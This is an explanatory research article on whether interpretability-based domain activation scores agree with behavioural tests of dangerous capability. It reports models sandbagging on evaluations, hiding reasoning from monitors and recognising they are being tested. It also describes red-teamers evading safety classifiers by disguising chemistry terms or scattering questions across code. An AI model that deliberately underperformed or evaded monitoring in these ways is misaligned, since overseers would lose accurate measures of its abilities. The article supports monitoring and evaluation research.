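# Do interpretability-based domain scores agree with behavioural tests of dangerous capability in language models?

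## What is a domain activation score, and what would it be checked against?

A domain activation score is a number that summarises how strongly a language model's internal activity responds to one subject, such as biology, chemistry or computer hacking, while the model processes text. It comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens in a model between its input and its output. In most tests for dangerous capability, testers instead give a model questions or tasks and grade its output. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems, including their abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology. An internal score that agreed with behavioural tests would be useful because computing it takes far fewer resources.

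### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which the model's layers revise one after another. These numbers are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Each token therefore has one vector at each layer, *h*, which is the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of the layers so far.

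Reading such a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time works badly. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent more concepts than its vectors have entries if each concept comes up rarely and has its own direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the others. A direction that responds to a recognisable kind of content is called a feature. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature's activity changes the model's behaviour in the matching way. A domain score uses only the first part of this definition, the response to content.

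The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes an activity for each feature *i*,

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by multiplying each feature's direction by its activity and adding up the results. Training penalises two things at once, the error in the rebuilt vector and the total activity of the features, and the second penalty pushes most activities to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that year, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On an average token fewer than 300 features were active, and the rebuilt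 vectors captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals. That leaves up to a third that no score built on those features could see.

An SAE is trained without feature labels, so researchers label each feature afterwards, using the passages that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues had another model grade about a thousand activations for each of four features. Strong activations matched the label well, but weak ones matched it less closely. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The team found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature activates when its subject appears. A score that sums feature activity can suffer from both problems, because weak off-topic activations add noise to the total and insensitive features leave out relevant text.

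### Building the score

There is no standard recipe, but the published work supplies most of the parts.

The designer starts with a feature catalogue, which lists the features that count as "biology" or "cyber", and the rule used to choose them. One natural rule is to run biology text and ordinary text through the model, keep the features whose activity differs most, and then check their labels. *SAFER* (2025) uses a similar method to find safety features in reward models, which grade other models' answers. It selects features whose activity differs strongly between preferred and rejected answers, has GPT-4o rate each feature's relevance to safety, and keeps only those rated 5, the top score.

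Other selection rules produce different catalogues of features. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, built a monitor that labels the topic of each token in a conversation, and tried several ways of choosing 150 features out of 16,384 at each layer. One rule selects the features with the largest total activity. Another selects those whose average activity differs most between topics, relative to its spread within a topic. A feature that is active on nearly all English prose could rank first by total activity but be useless for distinguishing biology from billing.

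A dictionary may also lack good features for the concept the designer wants to measure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, reports that, more often than not, no small set of SAE features captures a useful concept. For example, SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them.

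The designer next chooses one fixed set of prompts for every model and decides whether to score the text a model reads or the text it writes. The calculation is the same for both, because a model of this type computes a token's activations in the same way whether it reads or writes the token. Mallagundla and Patel rely on this when they train their monitor on finished conversations and run it on answers still in progress. But if each model writes its own answers, the scores no longer come from the same text. A model that refuses a question about viruses, for example, will produce a short answer with little virology in it.

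The rest is averaging. For a domain *D* with catalogue *C*, and a prompt *p* of *T* tokens, the designer averages each feature over the tokens and then averages over the catalogue:

$$r_D(p) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(h_t).$$

The score is the mean of this quantity over the prompt set *P*, measured against a reference set of neutral text:

$$S_D = \frac{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} r_D(p) - \mu_D}{\sigma_D},$$

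where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *r* over the neutral prompts. A designer could weight the features unequally, or take each feature's peak in place of its average.

Suppose there are two domains with two features each, and two prompts, one about making vaccines and one about a stolen password. In the vaccine prompt, shortened to four tokens, the "virus" feature has activities 0, 4, 6 and 2, which average to 3. The other averages are also invented for illustration.

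| Feature (domain) | Vaccine prompt | Password prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Virus (biology) | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Cell culture (biology) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Exploit code (cyber) | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Network ports (cyber) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Biology averages 1.1 across the two prompts (2.0 on the vaccine prompt and 0.2 on the password prompt), and cyber averages 0.5 (0.1 and 0.9). If biology has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on neutral text (recipes, weather reports), its score is (1.1 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 2. If cyber has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on the same text, its score is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 4.

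Before normalisation, the biology score was more than twice the cyber score, and afterwards it is half the cyber score, although the model is the same. The order reversed because the recipes in the reference text activate some biology features and hardly any cyber ones. Prompt length also affects the scores. Adding four tokens of small talk to the end of the vaccine prompt would halve its biology averages. These are ordinary design decisions, but a domain score means very little unless its catalogue, prompts and reference text are reported with it.

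A simpler alternative to the SAE is a linear probe, a classifier that a researcher trains directly on the activations with labelled examples. Mallagundla and Patel summarise mixed results from earlier work. In some studies SAE features gave no consistent gain or did worse than linear probes, while in others they did better. Some practical guidance also recommends against an SAE when the target concept is known in advance, as biology and hacking are. In their own comparison, detectors that used raw activations matched the SAE versions only once they were several times larger. The main reasons to use SAE features here are therefore that the detectors can be smaller and that researchers can see which features drove the total.

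### The three behavioural measures

In testing, a score's criterion is the outcome it should predict. Dangerous capability has three main candidate criteria, and each yields a different kind of number.

A hazardous-knowledge benchmark is a set of questions whose answers would help someone cause serious harm. Two examples are the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model's score is its accuracy, the percentage of questions it gets right.

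In an agentic cyber task, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and many steps to solve a security problem like breaking into a practice server. The result is a success rate over tasks or repeated attempts. This rate depends on the model and on its tools, prompts and time limit. Testers' efforts to draw out the model's best performance are called elicitation.

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task. Some participants work with the model and others work without it, and the result is the difference between the groups, such as in the share who finish or the quality of their plans. Each result for one model requires a whole experiment, so uplift results are much scarcer than benchmark accuracies.

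### What "validated" can mean

A developer who calls a domain score validated could be making any of three claims, and they need different data.

The flagging claim is that the score separates conversations about a domain from other conversations. Testing it requires many conversations labelled by topic. Mallagundla and Patel provide good evidence of this kind. They generated 10,000 synthetic conversations on seven business topics, including law, finance and healthcare, and trained small detectors on SAE features from two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The detectors also worked on text as the models generated it. Inserting off-topic asides, removing topics or reordering sections lowered their macro-F1, a measure of labelling accuracy with a maximum of 100, by at most 5 points. The topics did not include weapons or hacking, and a trained detector is more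 complex than an average, but SAE features very likely carry information about topic.

The ranking claim is that the score orders different models by dangerous capability. Here each model counts as a single data point, made up of its domain score and its behavioural result, no matter how many conversations are run with it.

The warning claim is that when the score rises from one version of a model to the next, capability has risen too. Testing this requires a series of versions with behavioural results for each.

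Success at flagging leaves ranking open, and a little algebra shows why. Write the unnormalised score of model *m* on prompt *p* as

$$r(m,p) = a_m + g_m\, b_p + \text{noise},$$

where *b* is the amount of biology in the prompt, *a* is the model's background level, and *g* is its gain, the amount by which a given dose of biology lifts the score. A flagging study compares prompts within one model. It succeeds whenever *g* is positive and large next to the noise. A ranking study gives every model the same prompts, so *b* no longer varies, and subtracting the neutral baseline removes most of *a*. What remains is *g*, divided by the model's own σ. For the ranking claim to hold, that ratio has to grow with dangerous capability. The flagging study established only that it was comfortably above zero in each model.

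Two models given the same biology prompts might score 2 and 4, even if both separate biology from cooking almost perfectly. The model that scores 4 may know more virology, its dictionary may divide biology among features that respond more sharply, or its features may be less active on the neutral baseline. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to code with security holes and to abstract discussion of security holes. They warned against inferring much from the existence of such features alone, because knowing about lies is different from being able to lie.

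Either the ranking claim or the warning claim could also be true without the other. If each developer's models have their own arbitrary scale, a score could track improvement across versions of one model and still rank models from different developers wrongly. Or it could correctly rank a panel of models ranging from very weak to very strong, but be too coarse to detect one modest upgrade. The warning claim has at least a distant precedent. Sharkey and colleagues point to research in which the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt correlated with the emergence of induction heads, a mechanism that looks back for earlier occurrences of a token. Those researchers had an account of how the mechanism could produce the ability, which a feature labelled "virus" lacks.

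There is very little direct evidence, and there appears to be no published study that compares domain scores with all three kinds of behavioural result across a set of models.

### Why anyone wants an internal score

The most obvious reason to use a domain activation score is that it takes less time and labour than an uplift study, which needs recruits, supervision and often weeks. A model computes its activations anyway, so once an SAE exists, scoring a prompt takes little more than one additional matrix multiplication per layer. Training the SAE also takes compute, however. Sharkey and colleagues note that an SAE typically has more parameters than the layer it describes, and a new model generally needs new SAEs.

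A domain activation score could also be computed for every conversation after release, whereas benchmarks and uplift studies are run only occasionally. Sharkey and colleagues compare this kind of passive monitoring to content moderation. For this use, the score needs to do little more than flag conversations about the domain. A monitor that spots conversations about nerve agents is useful whether or not its average score reflects the model's skill in chemistry.

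A more pressing reason is that behavioural tests depend on the model doing its best, and models sometimes sandbag, which means they deliberately underperform on an evaluation. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI found examples of this in its own tests of its GPT-6 Astra model, and that the company is looking into activation monitoring as one alternative to relying on the model's written reasoning.

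That written reasoning used to be the natural place to look for a withheld ability, but it is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from the institute's pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team had expected. One test measured how well models solve mathematics problems with no written working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

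A model's activations can hold information that its written reasoning leaves out. When auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into plain English. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed the model recognizing more than 5% of the time that it was in a test, while its visible reasoning hardly ever mentioned the possibility in most of them. This supports examining activations in general, but it gives less support to domain scores, which are meant to measure a lasting ability, such as designing a pathogen, rather than a model's awareness at a given moment.

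A model that sandbags on virology questions will presumably still have active virology features, so its domain score may well stay high while its benchmark accuracy drops. This is an advantage only if the score tracks ability. If it tracks the topic of the question, it would also be high in a model with no dangerous virology knowledge.

A more ambitious hope is that interpretability could show that a capability is absent. Behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present, as Barez and colleagues point out. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that, with a complete inventory of a model's parts, one might find that none of them relates to bioweapons and conclude that the model probably cannot tell anyone how to make them. This is called enumerative safety. Current dictionaries are far from complete. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with SAE reconstructions from a dictionary of 16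 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A low biology score from a dictionary like that could mean that the model has little knowledge of biology or that the dictionary is missing relevant features.

At least one study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), has also tested internal methods fairly directly against sandbagging. One team trained models to hide their abilities unless given a password, and another team tried to catch them. The sandbagging models got past tests that looked only at outputs by imitating weaker models. Probes on activations showed promise, but they were so hard to calibrate and validate that the second team did not fully trust the results. Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore full ability in every sandbagging model. Models that hide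 ability on their own initiative may be harder to unlock than models with a planted password. Even so, a developer who can retrain a model has an alternative to the domain score that measures performance directly.

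## Does a high score show that a model is able, or only that the topic is present?

A model may keep a high biology score while hiding its virology knowledge, but a model without that knowledge may also score high. Features labelled "biology" or "cyber" can become active for at least five reasons, and a domain activation score combines the activity from all of them.

| What can raise the score | What it means | What would change it alone |
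|---|---|---|
| Topic | The text is about biology or hacking | Swapping the text for a recipe |
| Recognition of hazard | The model represents the content as dangerous | Replacing a nerve agent with a food colouring |
| Stored knowledge | The model holds facts that the text does not supply | Training on more virology papers |
| Readiness to refuse | The model tends to decline such requests | More or less safety training |
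| Ability to carry out a task | The model can turn facts, plans and tools into a finished result | Practice on long tasks with tools |

Suppose a user pastes in a newspaper report about a nerve-agent attack and asks for a three-sentence summary. The report is about chemistry and poisoning, so topic features and hazard features should both be active. But a small model can write the summary by shortening the report, without knowing how to make the nerve agent or being able to plan the work.

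Topic is a property of the text, but the other four are properties of the model, so they can differ between models that read the same text. Any of the four could increase a model's gain *g* in the earlier formula, but the ranking claim is valid only if *g* tracks dangerous capability. If safety training makes hazard and refusal features respond more strongly, then a model with more careful safety training would look more dangerous than another model with the same knowledge.

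### Refusal features that fire on ordinary biology

DeLeeuw (2026) tried to measure some of these causes separately in *BioRefusalAudit*, which examined whether a model's refusal of a biology question goes any deeper than its wording. DeLeeuw, an independent researcher, built the audit in one weekend at a hackathon, mostly on a consumer graphics card, so its numbers are best read as pilot results.

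The audit sorts SAE features into five categories: biology content, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging and features that correlate with deception. It averages each feature over the tokens the model writes and combines the results by category, much as a domain score does. It then compares the five category scores, *f*, with a label for the visible response, *s*, which records whether the model complied, refused, hedged and so on:

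$$D = 1 - \cos(f,\; T^{\top} s).$$

The matrix *T* maps the response label to the pattern of features expected with it. *D* is near 0 when the features match the response and rises as they diverge. A refusal would get a high *D* if hazard features were active and refusal features were not.

DeLeeuw wrote 75 prompts, of which 23 were benign biology, 30 were dual-use and 22 were hazard-adjacent. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, *D* averaged 0.467 for the benign prompts and 0.669 for the hazard-adjacent ones. Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was 1.29, a large effect. But the range of plausible averages was almost the same for the dual-use and hazard-adjacent prompts, so the measure mainly separated benign biology from the other two groups.

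Even that separation reversed in a held-out calibration with differently framed prompts. Cohen's *d* was −0.97, which means that benign prompts scored about one standard deviation higher than hazardous ones on average. DeLeeuw had fitted *T* on the same 75 prompts that the audit scored. A plain average of feature activity has no fitted matrix and might be steadier, but DeLeeuw chose the catalogue's features by how well they separated the tiers, and on inspection many of the top ones responded to general technical or governance vocabulary.

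The refusal features did worse. In a follow-up with 100 more explicit prompts per tier, the audit flagged active refusal features during compliance on 82% of the benign biology prompts, 76% of the dual-use prompts and 33% of the hazard-adjacent ones. The model complied with 84%, 76% and 33% of these prompts, respectively. If the flag fired only on answers that complied, as its name implies, then the "refusal" features were active in nearly all of those answers. DeLeeuw suggests that they may detect biology, but they may also just be active on most technical prose.

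One very clean result in *BioRefusalAudit* deserves some suspicion. On Gemma 4 E2B, a newer small model, *D* averaged 0.896 when the model complied and 0.249 when it refused, with no overlap between the two groups. But the formula for *D* includes the response label, so *D* would take one value for compliance and another for refusal even if the internal features hardly changed from prompt to prompt. The standard deviations within the groups were only 0.001 and 0.004, about what one would expect in that case. DeLeeuw also trained the SAE for this model in roughly 35 minutes and says that nobody has validated it as a hazard detector.

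In behavioural tests, a model's readiness to refuse can vary a great deal without any change in what it could tell someone. Gemma 4 E2B refused 65 of the 75 prompts with the usual chat formatting and none without it, though its weights, and so its stored knowledge, were the same both times. Gemma 2 2B refused a quarter to a half of questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms, depending on the length limit, but none of the hazard-adjacent biology prompts. Each psilocybin group had only three or four prompts, so those rates are rough.

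### Activations that separate cases better than answers do

A signal that is stronger inside a model than in its answers could help people detect hidden ability. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report such a signal in medicine. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, 400 short patient cases. Physicians had judged 256 of them benign and 144 hazardous, meaning that the patient needed urgent attention or faced some other serious risk.

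A linear probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The model's written answers identified only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. Basu and colleagues call this difference a knowledge-action gap of 53 percentage points.

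The gap is probably real, but much smaller than that. AUROC and the share of hazards caught are different quantities, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. The 45.1% also depends on a keyword search that missed some correct warnings because the model phrased them in the third person. A better search raised the figure to 72.9%.

The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients' records. The physician's half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, so a classifier that could only tell the two styles of writing apart would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe scored 95.4% as early as layer 3 of 28, where activations probably reflect wording more than medical judgement. The probe was also trained on the physicians' labels, which showed which differences mattered, while the model wrote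 its answers without them.

Basu and colleagues also tested whether hazard features could change the model's answers. They trained an SAE on the middle layer and found 3,695 features significantly associated with hazardous cases. Then they fixed the 20 strongest at the levels typical of correctly caught hazards. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and made none of the 65 correct answers wrong, even at double strength. They think later layers compensated for the change. But the SAE was weak. It was trained on about 63,000 tokens and had about 1,455 features active per token, and clamping random features had no effect either. A better SAE might give a different result.

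### Why activity need not predict effect

Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis is the method that most directly addresses this question. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the method, which removes one active feature in many different contexts and records the effect on the model's output each time.

Because an SAE's rebuilt vector is a sum of feature directions, removing feature *i* always changes it along the same line, by an amount that depends on the activity. The remaining layers then process the altered vector together with the rest of the context, and their result is a list of logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. For each context *c*, the method computes

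$$\Delta_i^{(c)} = \text{logits without feature } i \;-\; \text{logits with feature } i.$$

Both runs use the SAE's rebuilt vector, so errors in the rebuilding do not distort the comparison. If the feature had one consistent effect, these changes would all point the same way. The method checks this by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of *n* contexts:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos\!\left(\Delta_i^{(a)}, \Delta_i^{(b)}\right).$$

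A value near 1 means that removing the feature pushes the output in the same direction everywhere. Lower values lead to further tests, such as checking whether the changes stay within a few directions.

Hoang and colleagues applied this to three kinds of SAE on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 10,632 features from a factual task, naming the country a city is in, that were active in enough contexts to analyse, 25 had a single consistent direction. About a fifth had some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Of 239 features from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule, only 3 had a single consistent direction. That makes sense, since a feature that helps with copying must make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in the next.

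A feature can matter even if its effects vary. One that helped a model recall virology should make different words more likely in different sentences. Hoang and colleagues also removed whole sets of features at once. In one labelling task, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active ones left it at about 94%. A domain score based on activity alone therefore can't show which features matter. That requires an intervention, such as removing the features and checking whether accuracy on a benchmark falls.

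The same experiments suggest that any catalogue sorted by subject may miss features for general operations. None of the features that Hoang and colleagues selected for copying and rule-following appeared in the city-and-country set. An agentic cyber task requires many such operations, like carrying a file name from one command to the next. A catalogue of "cyber" features would leave them out, so the score could miss much of the difference between a model that can discuss an attack and one that can complete it. This extrapolation is plausible, but it rests on toy tasks and one layer of one small model.

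Clear feature labels do not settle whether a high score reflects ability or only the presence of a topic. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked the SAEs by how interpretable their features were and by how well they could steer the model's output. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of about 0.3, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. When they kept only the features with the strongest effect on the next token, the agreement disappeared.

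### Where internal signals work well

Features can nevertheless identify content in fine detail. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) catalogued 1,758 safety-related features for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. They wrote pairs of queries that were as similar as possible except that one contained a sensitive concept, and looked for features that were active only on that one. This controls for wording much better than comparing biology papers with recipes. The catalogue does not cover biology, chemistry or hacking, but the same method would work for them.

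The number of safety features found in the same model depended heavily on the SAE. At one site, an SAE that allowed 200 active features at a time yielded 1,160 safety features, one that allowed 1,000 yielded 264, and one that allowed 2,000 yielded none. A designer who used only the last SAE would have no catalogue and might wrongly conclude that the model had no safety-related concepts.

*Safe-SAIL* also has the best hint that feature activity can follow stored knowledge. Weng and colleagues gave the model only the addresses of 20 pornographic websites and asked 50 times for the main function of each. The activity of three features was closely linked to how often the model identified the site as adult. Since the prompt never described the site, the model had to supply some of that information itself. But many of the addresses revealed the answer, and two of the three features followed patterns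 in the structure of the address. The exception was OnlyFans, which the model confidently classified as adult while all three features were nearly inactive. Its name is not explicit, so it is the kind of case in which a score for stored knowledge most needs to work.

The largest successes come from linear probes, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both developed to monitor for misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the monitors now running in Gemini. This task is a good test of whether a probe can detect more than the topic, because legitimate security work closely resembles an attack. Their test data includes harmless requests that experts chose because they resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

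| Test set | Error | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | Wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

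The selected probe flagged over 90% of the short attacks and under 7% of the harmless security questions, so it responds to more than the word "exploit". The topic still affects its results, since the probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts.

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all tokens, and a short harmful request surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code barely changes the average. The standard domain score also averages over all tokens, so the same problem applies to it. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A domain score meant for monitoring should do something similar.

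*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's counterpart for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a probe that reads activations from every layer while the model is answering. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to extract dangerous information, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, close to the rate for a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than that classifier, another sign that its score partly reflects the topic.

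Topic detection is good enough for a first stage when a better classifier follows it. In the full system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier. The final score for those conversations combines the two, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the second classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations, and the system marked 0.05% of all conversations for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of those passed on. OpenAI's first stage is simpler and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, only checks whether the content relates to biology.

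Attackers can also remove the topic from the text. Some of Anthropic's testers had models refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", or scattered a dangerous question across harmless-looking functions in a program. Catalogued chemistry features could activate fairly weakly during such a conversation even though the model was using its chemistry knowledge.

### SAE features against linear probes

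Both companies deployed probes on raw activations, without an SAE. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAE-based probes did worse than linear probes on raw activations at detecting harmful intent in user prompts when the test data was unlike the training data. The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of this result.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAE features sometimes did better than other methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team recalls repeatedly getting promising SAE results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

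These comparisons between SAE features and ordinary probes depend on details of the method. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026) contrasts them with work by Gallifant and colleagues, who classified text using SAE features pooled in various ways, against a baseline that used only the last token's activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probe all the tokens too, much of the apparent SAE advantage disappeared. The survey argues that good SAE results and small gains over probes can both be true, since the studies differ in their features, classifiers and baselines. Mallagundla and Patel's compact topic detectors fit this reading, as raw activations matched them only at several times the size.

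That defends SAE features as usable, which is a lower bar than being better. Newer results have not helped them much:

- *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) picked the single best SAE feature for each label and did the same with raw coordinates of the model's activations. The raw coordinates were the better detectors, although the two methods chose from pools of different sizes.
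- *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that SAE features for spotting malicious prompts can pick up accidental quirks of a dataset, just as raw activations can. A readable label on a feature does not prevent this.
- Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data whose true features they knew, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Hoang and colleagues add that, in the same work, SAEs with partly random, frozen weights did about as well as fully trained ones at classification.

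The last result is a particular problem for domain scores. If a biology classifier can perform decently using a partly random dictionary, then decent performance is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured the model's real biology concepts.

SAE features remain easier to inspect, but for flagging dangerous conversations a developer with labelled examples should start with a linear probe.

All of this evidence supports the flagging claim, and the deployed probes support it strongly. It gives very little support to the ranking or warning claims, because the labels in these studies describe conversations rather than what the model can do. A request for help with a cyberattack is labelled an attack whether the model reading it could carry out the attack or would produce broken code. A perfect probe would give that request the same high score in both models.

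## Can the score be compared between different models?

If one model has a biology score of 0.4 and another has a score of 0.6, the second is not necessarily more dangerous, or even more responsive to biology. Each score comes from a different SAE, with its own features, labels and scale, and changing the SAE can move a score from 0.6 to 0.4 without any change to the model.

### Two dictionaries for one model

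Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. For SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

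A later study is more reassuring. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They used a different model and matching rule from Paulo and Belrose, and smaller dictionaries, which tend to raise the overlap. Removing the features that reappeared almost every time damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, punctuation and other surface details.

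A designer could build the catalogue only from features that recur across SAEs trained with different seeds. Computing the score with several of these SAEs and reporting the spread would also help. If two seeds give 0.4 and 0.6 for the same model, a gap of 0.2 between two models could come from the choice of seed alone. No published domain score appears to have error bars of this kind.

SAEs can also look more stable than they are when their training runs share a starting point. Archetypal SAEs, which keep their features close to real data points, seemed to give similar dictionaries from different seeds. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the similarity to both runs starting from the same cluster centres. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google used one seed for all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection, so similarities between those dictionaries may overstate how well dictionaries trained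 from different seeds would agree.

### Splitting and absorption

Wider dictionaries cause a more systematic problem. A small SAE might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one might have separate features for algebra and geometry. This feature splitting does little harm if the designer finds all the resulting features.

Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on words starting with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead and supplied the information about the first letter. Removing that information from the "short" feature removed most of that feature's effect on the model's spelling answer.

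This happens because of the training objective. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE can either activate two features or fold the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and activate one. Both give the same rebuilt vector, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, more often in wider and sparser ones. The same pressure should apply to any pair of concepts where one implies the other, such as "anthrax" and "pathogen". A general pathogen feature could then fail to activate on the words that matter most.

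To see the effect on a score, take an invented ten-token prompt and a catalogue with two biology features. "Virus" has activity 4 on two tokens, so it averages 0.8. "Cell culture" has activity 2 on two other tokens, so it averages 0.4. Then replace the SAE with a wider one. Three things might happen to "virus":

- In a clean split, two narrower virus features take one token each, both at activity 4.
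- In an overlapping split, the general feature stays active on both tokens at 3, and a different narrow feature joins it on each, also at 3.
- In absorption, the general feature stays active on one token, and a "smallpox eradication" feature takes the other. The designer files that feature under history.

| Dictionary | Sum of feature averages | Mean over the catalogue | Tokens with any catalogued feature active |
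|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Wide, clean split | 1.2 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Wide, overlapping split | 1.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Wide, absorption | 0.8 | 0.4 | 30% |

The mean drops from 0.6 to 0.4 in all three cases, although the model has not changed. The sum stays the same after a clean split, but rises with overlap and falls with absorption. The count of active tokens varies least, but it doesn't measure how strong the activity is, and absorption still lowers it.

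Better SAEs could reduce the problem. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside a large one and trains each to rebuild the activations on its own, which helps keep general features intact. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 SAEs in *SAEBench*, and in their 2025 update absorption grew worse with width in every design except the Matryoshka SAE. They caution that most of their metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model, so a good score for an SAE on one model does not show that its features are comparable with another model's.

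### Five "danger" features in one Llama dictionary

Real catalogues are less tidy than the toy one. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists at least five features about danger in a single dictionary of 131,000 features for layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels. The third column lists next tokens that each feature makes more likely, and the last gives the share of tokens on which the feature is active.

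| Feature | Label, shortened | Tokens it promotes most | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2964 | Danger or hazardous conditions | "dangerous", "dangers", "danger" | 0.159% |
| 40176 | Health dangers of substances | "Epidemi", "Sesso", "Incident" | 0.081% |
| 59926 | Risk from malicious software | "dangerous", "dangers", "Dangerous" | 0.043% |
| 75634 | Weapons or dangerous objects | "LOY", "urg", "loy" | 0.034% |
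| 59904 | Risks to do with location | "Danger", "danger", "impending" | 0.020% |

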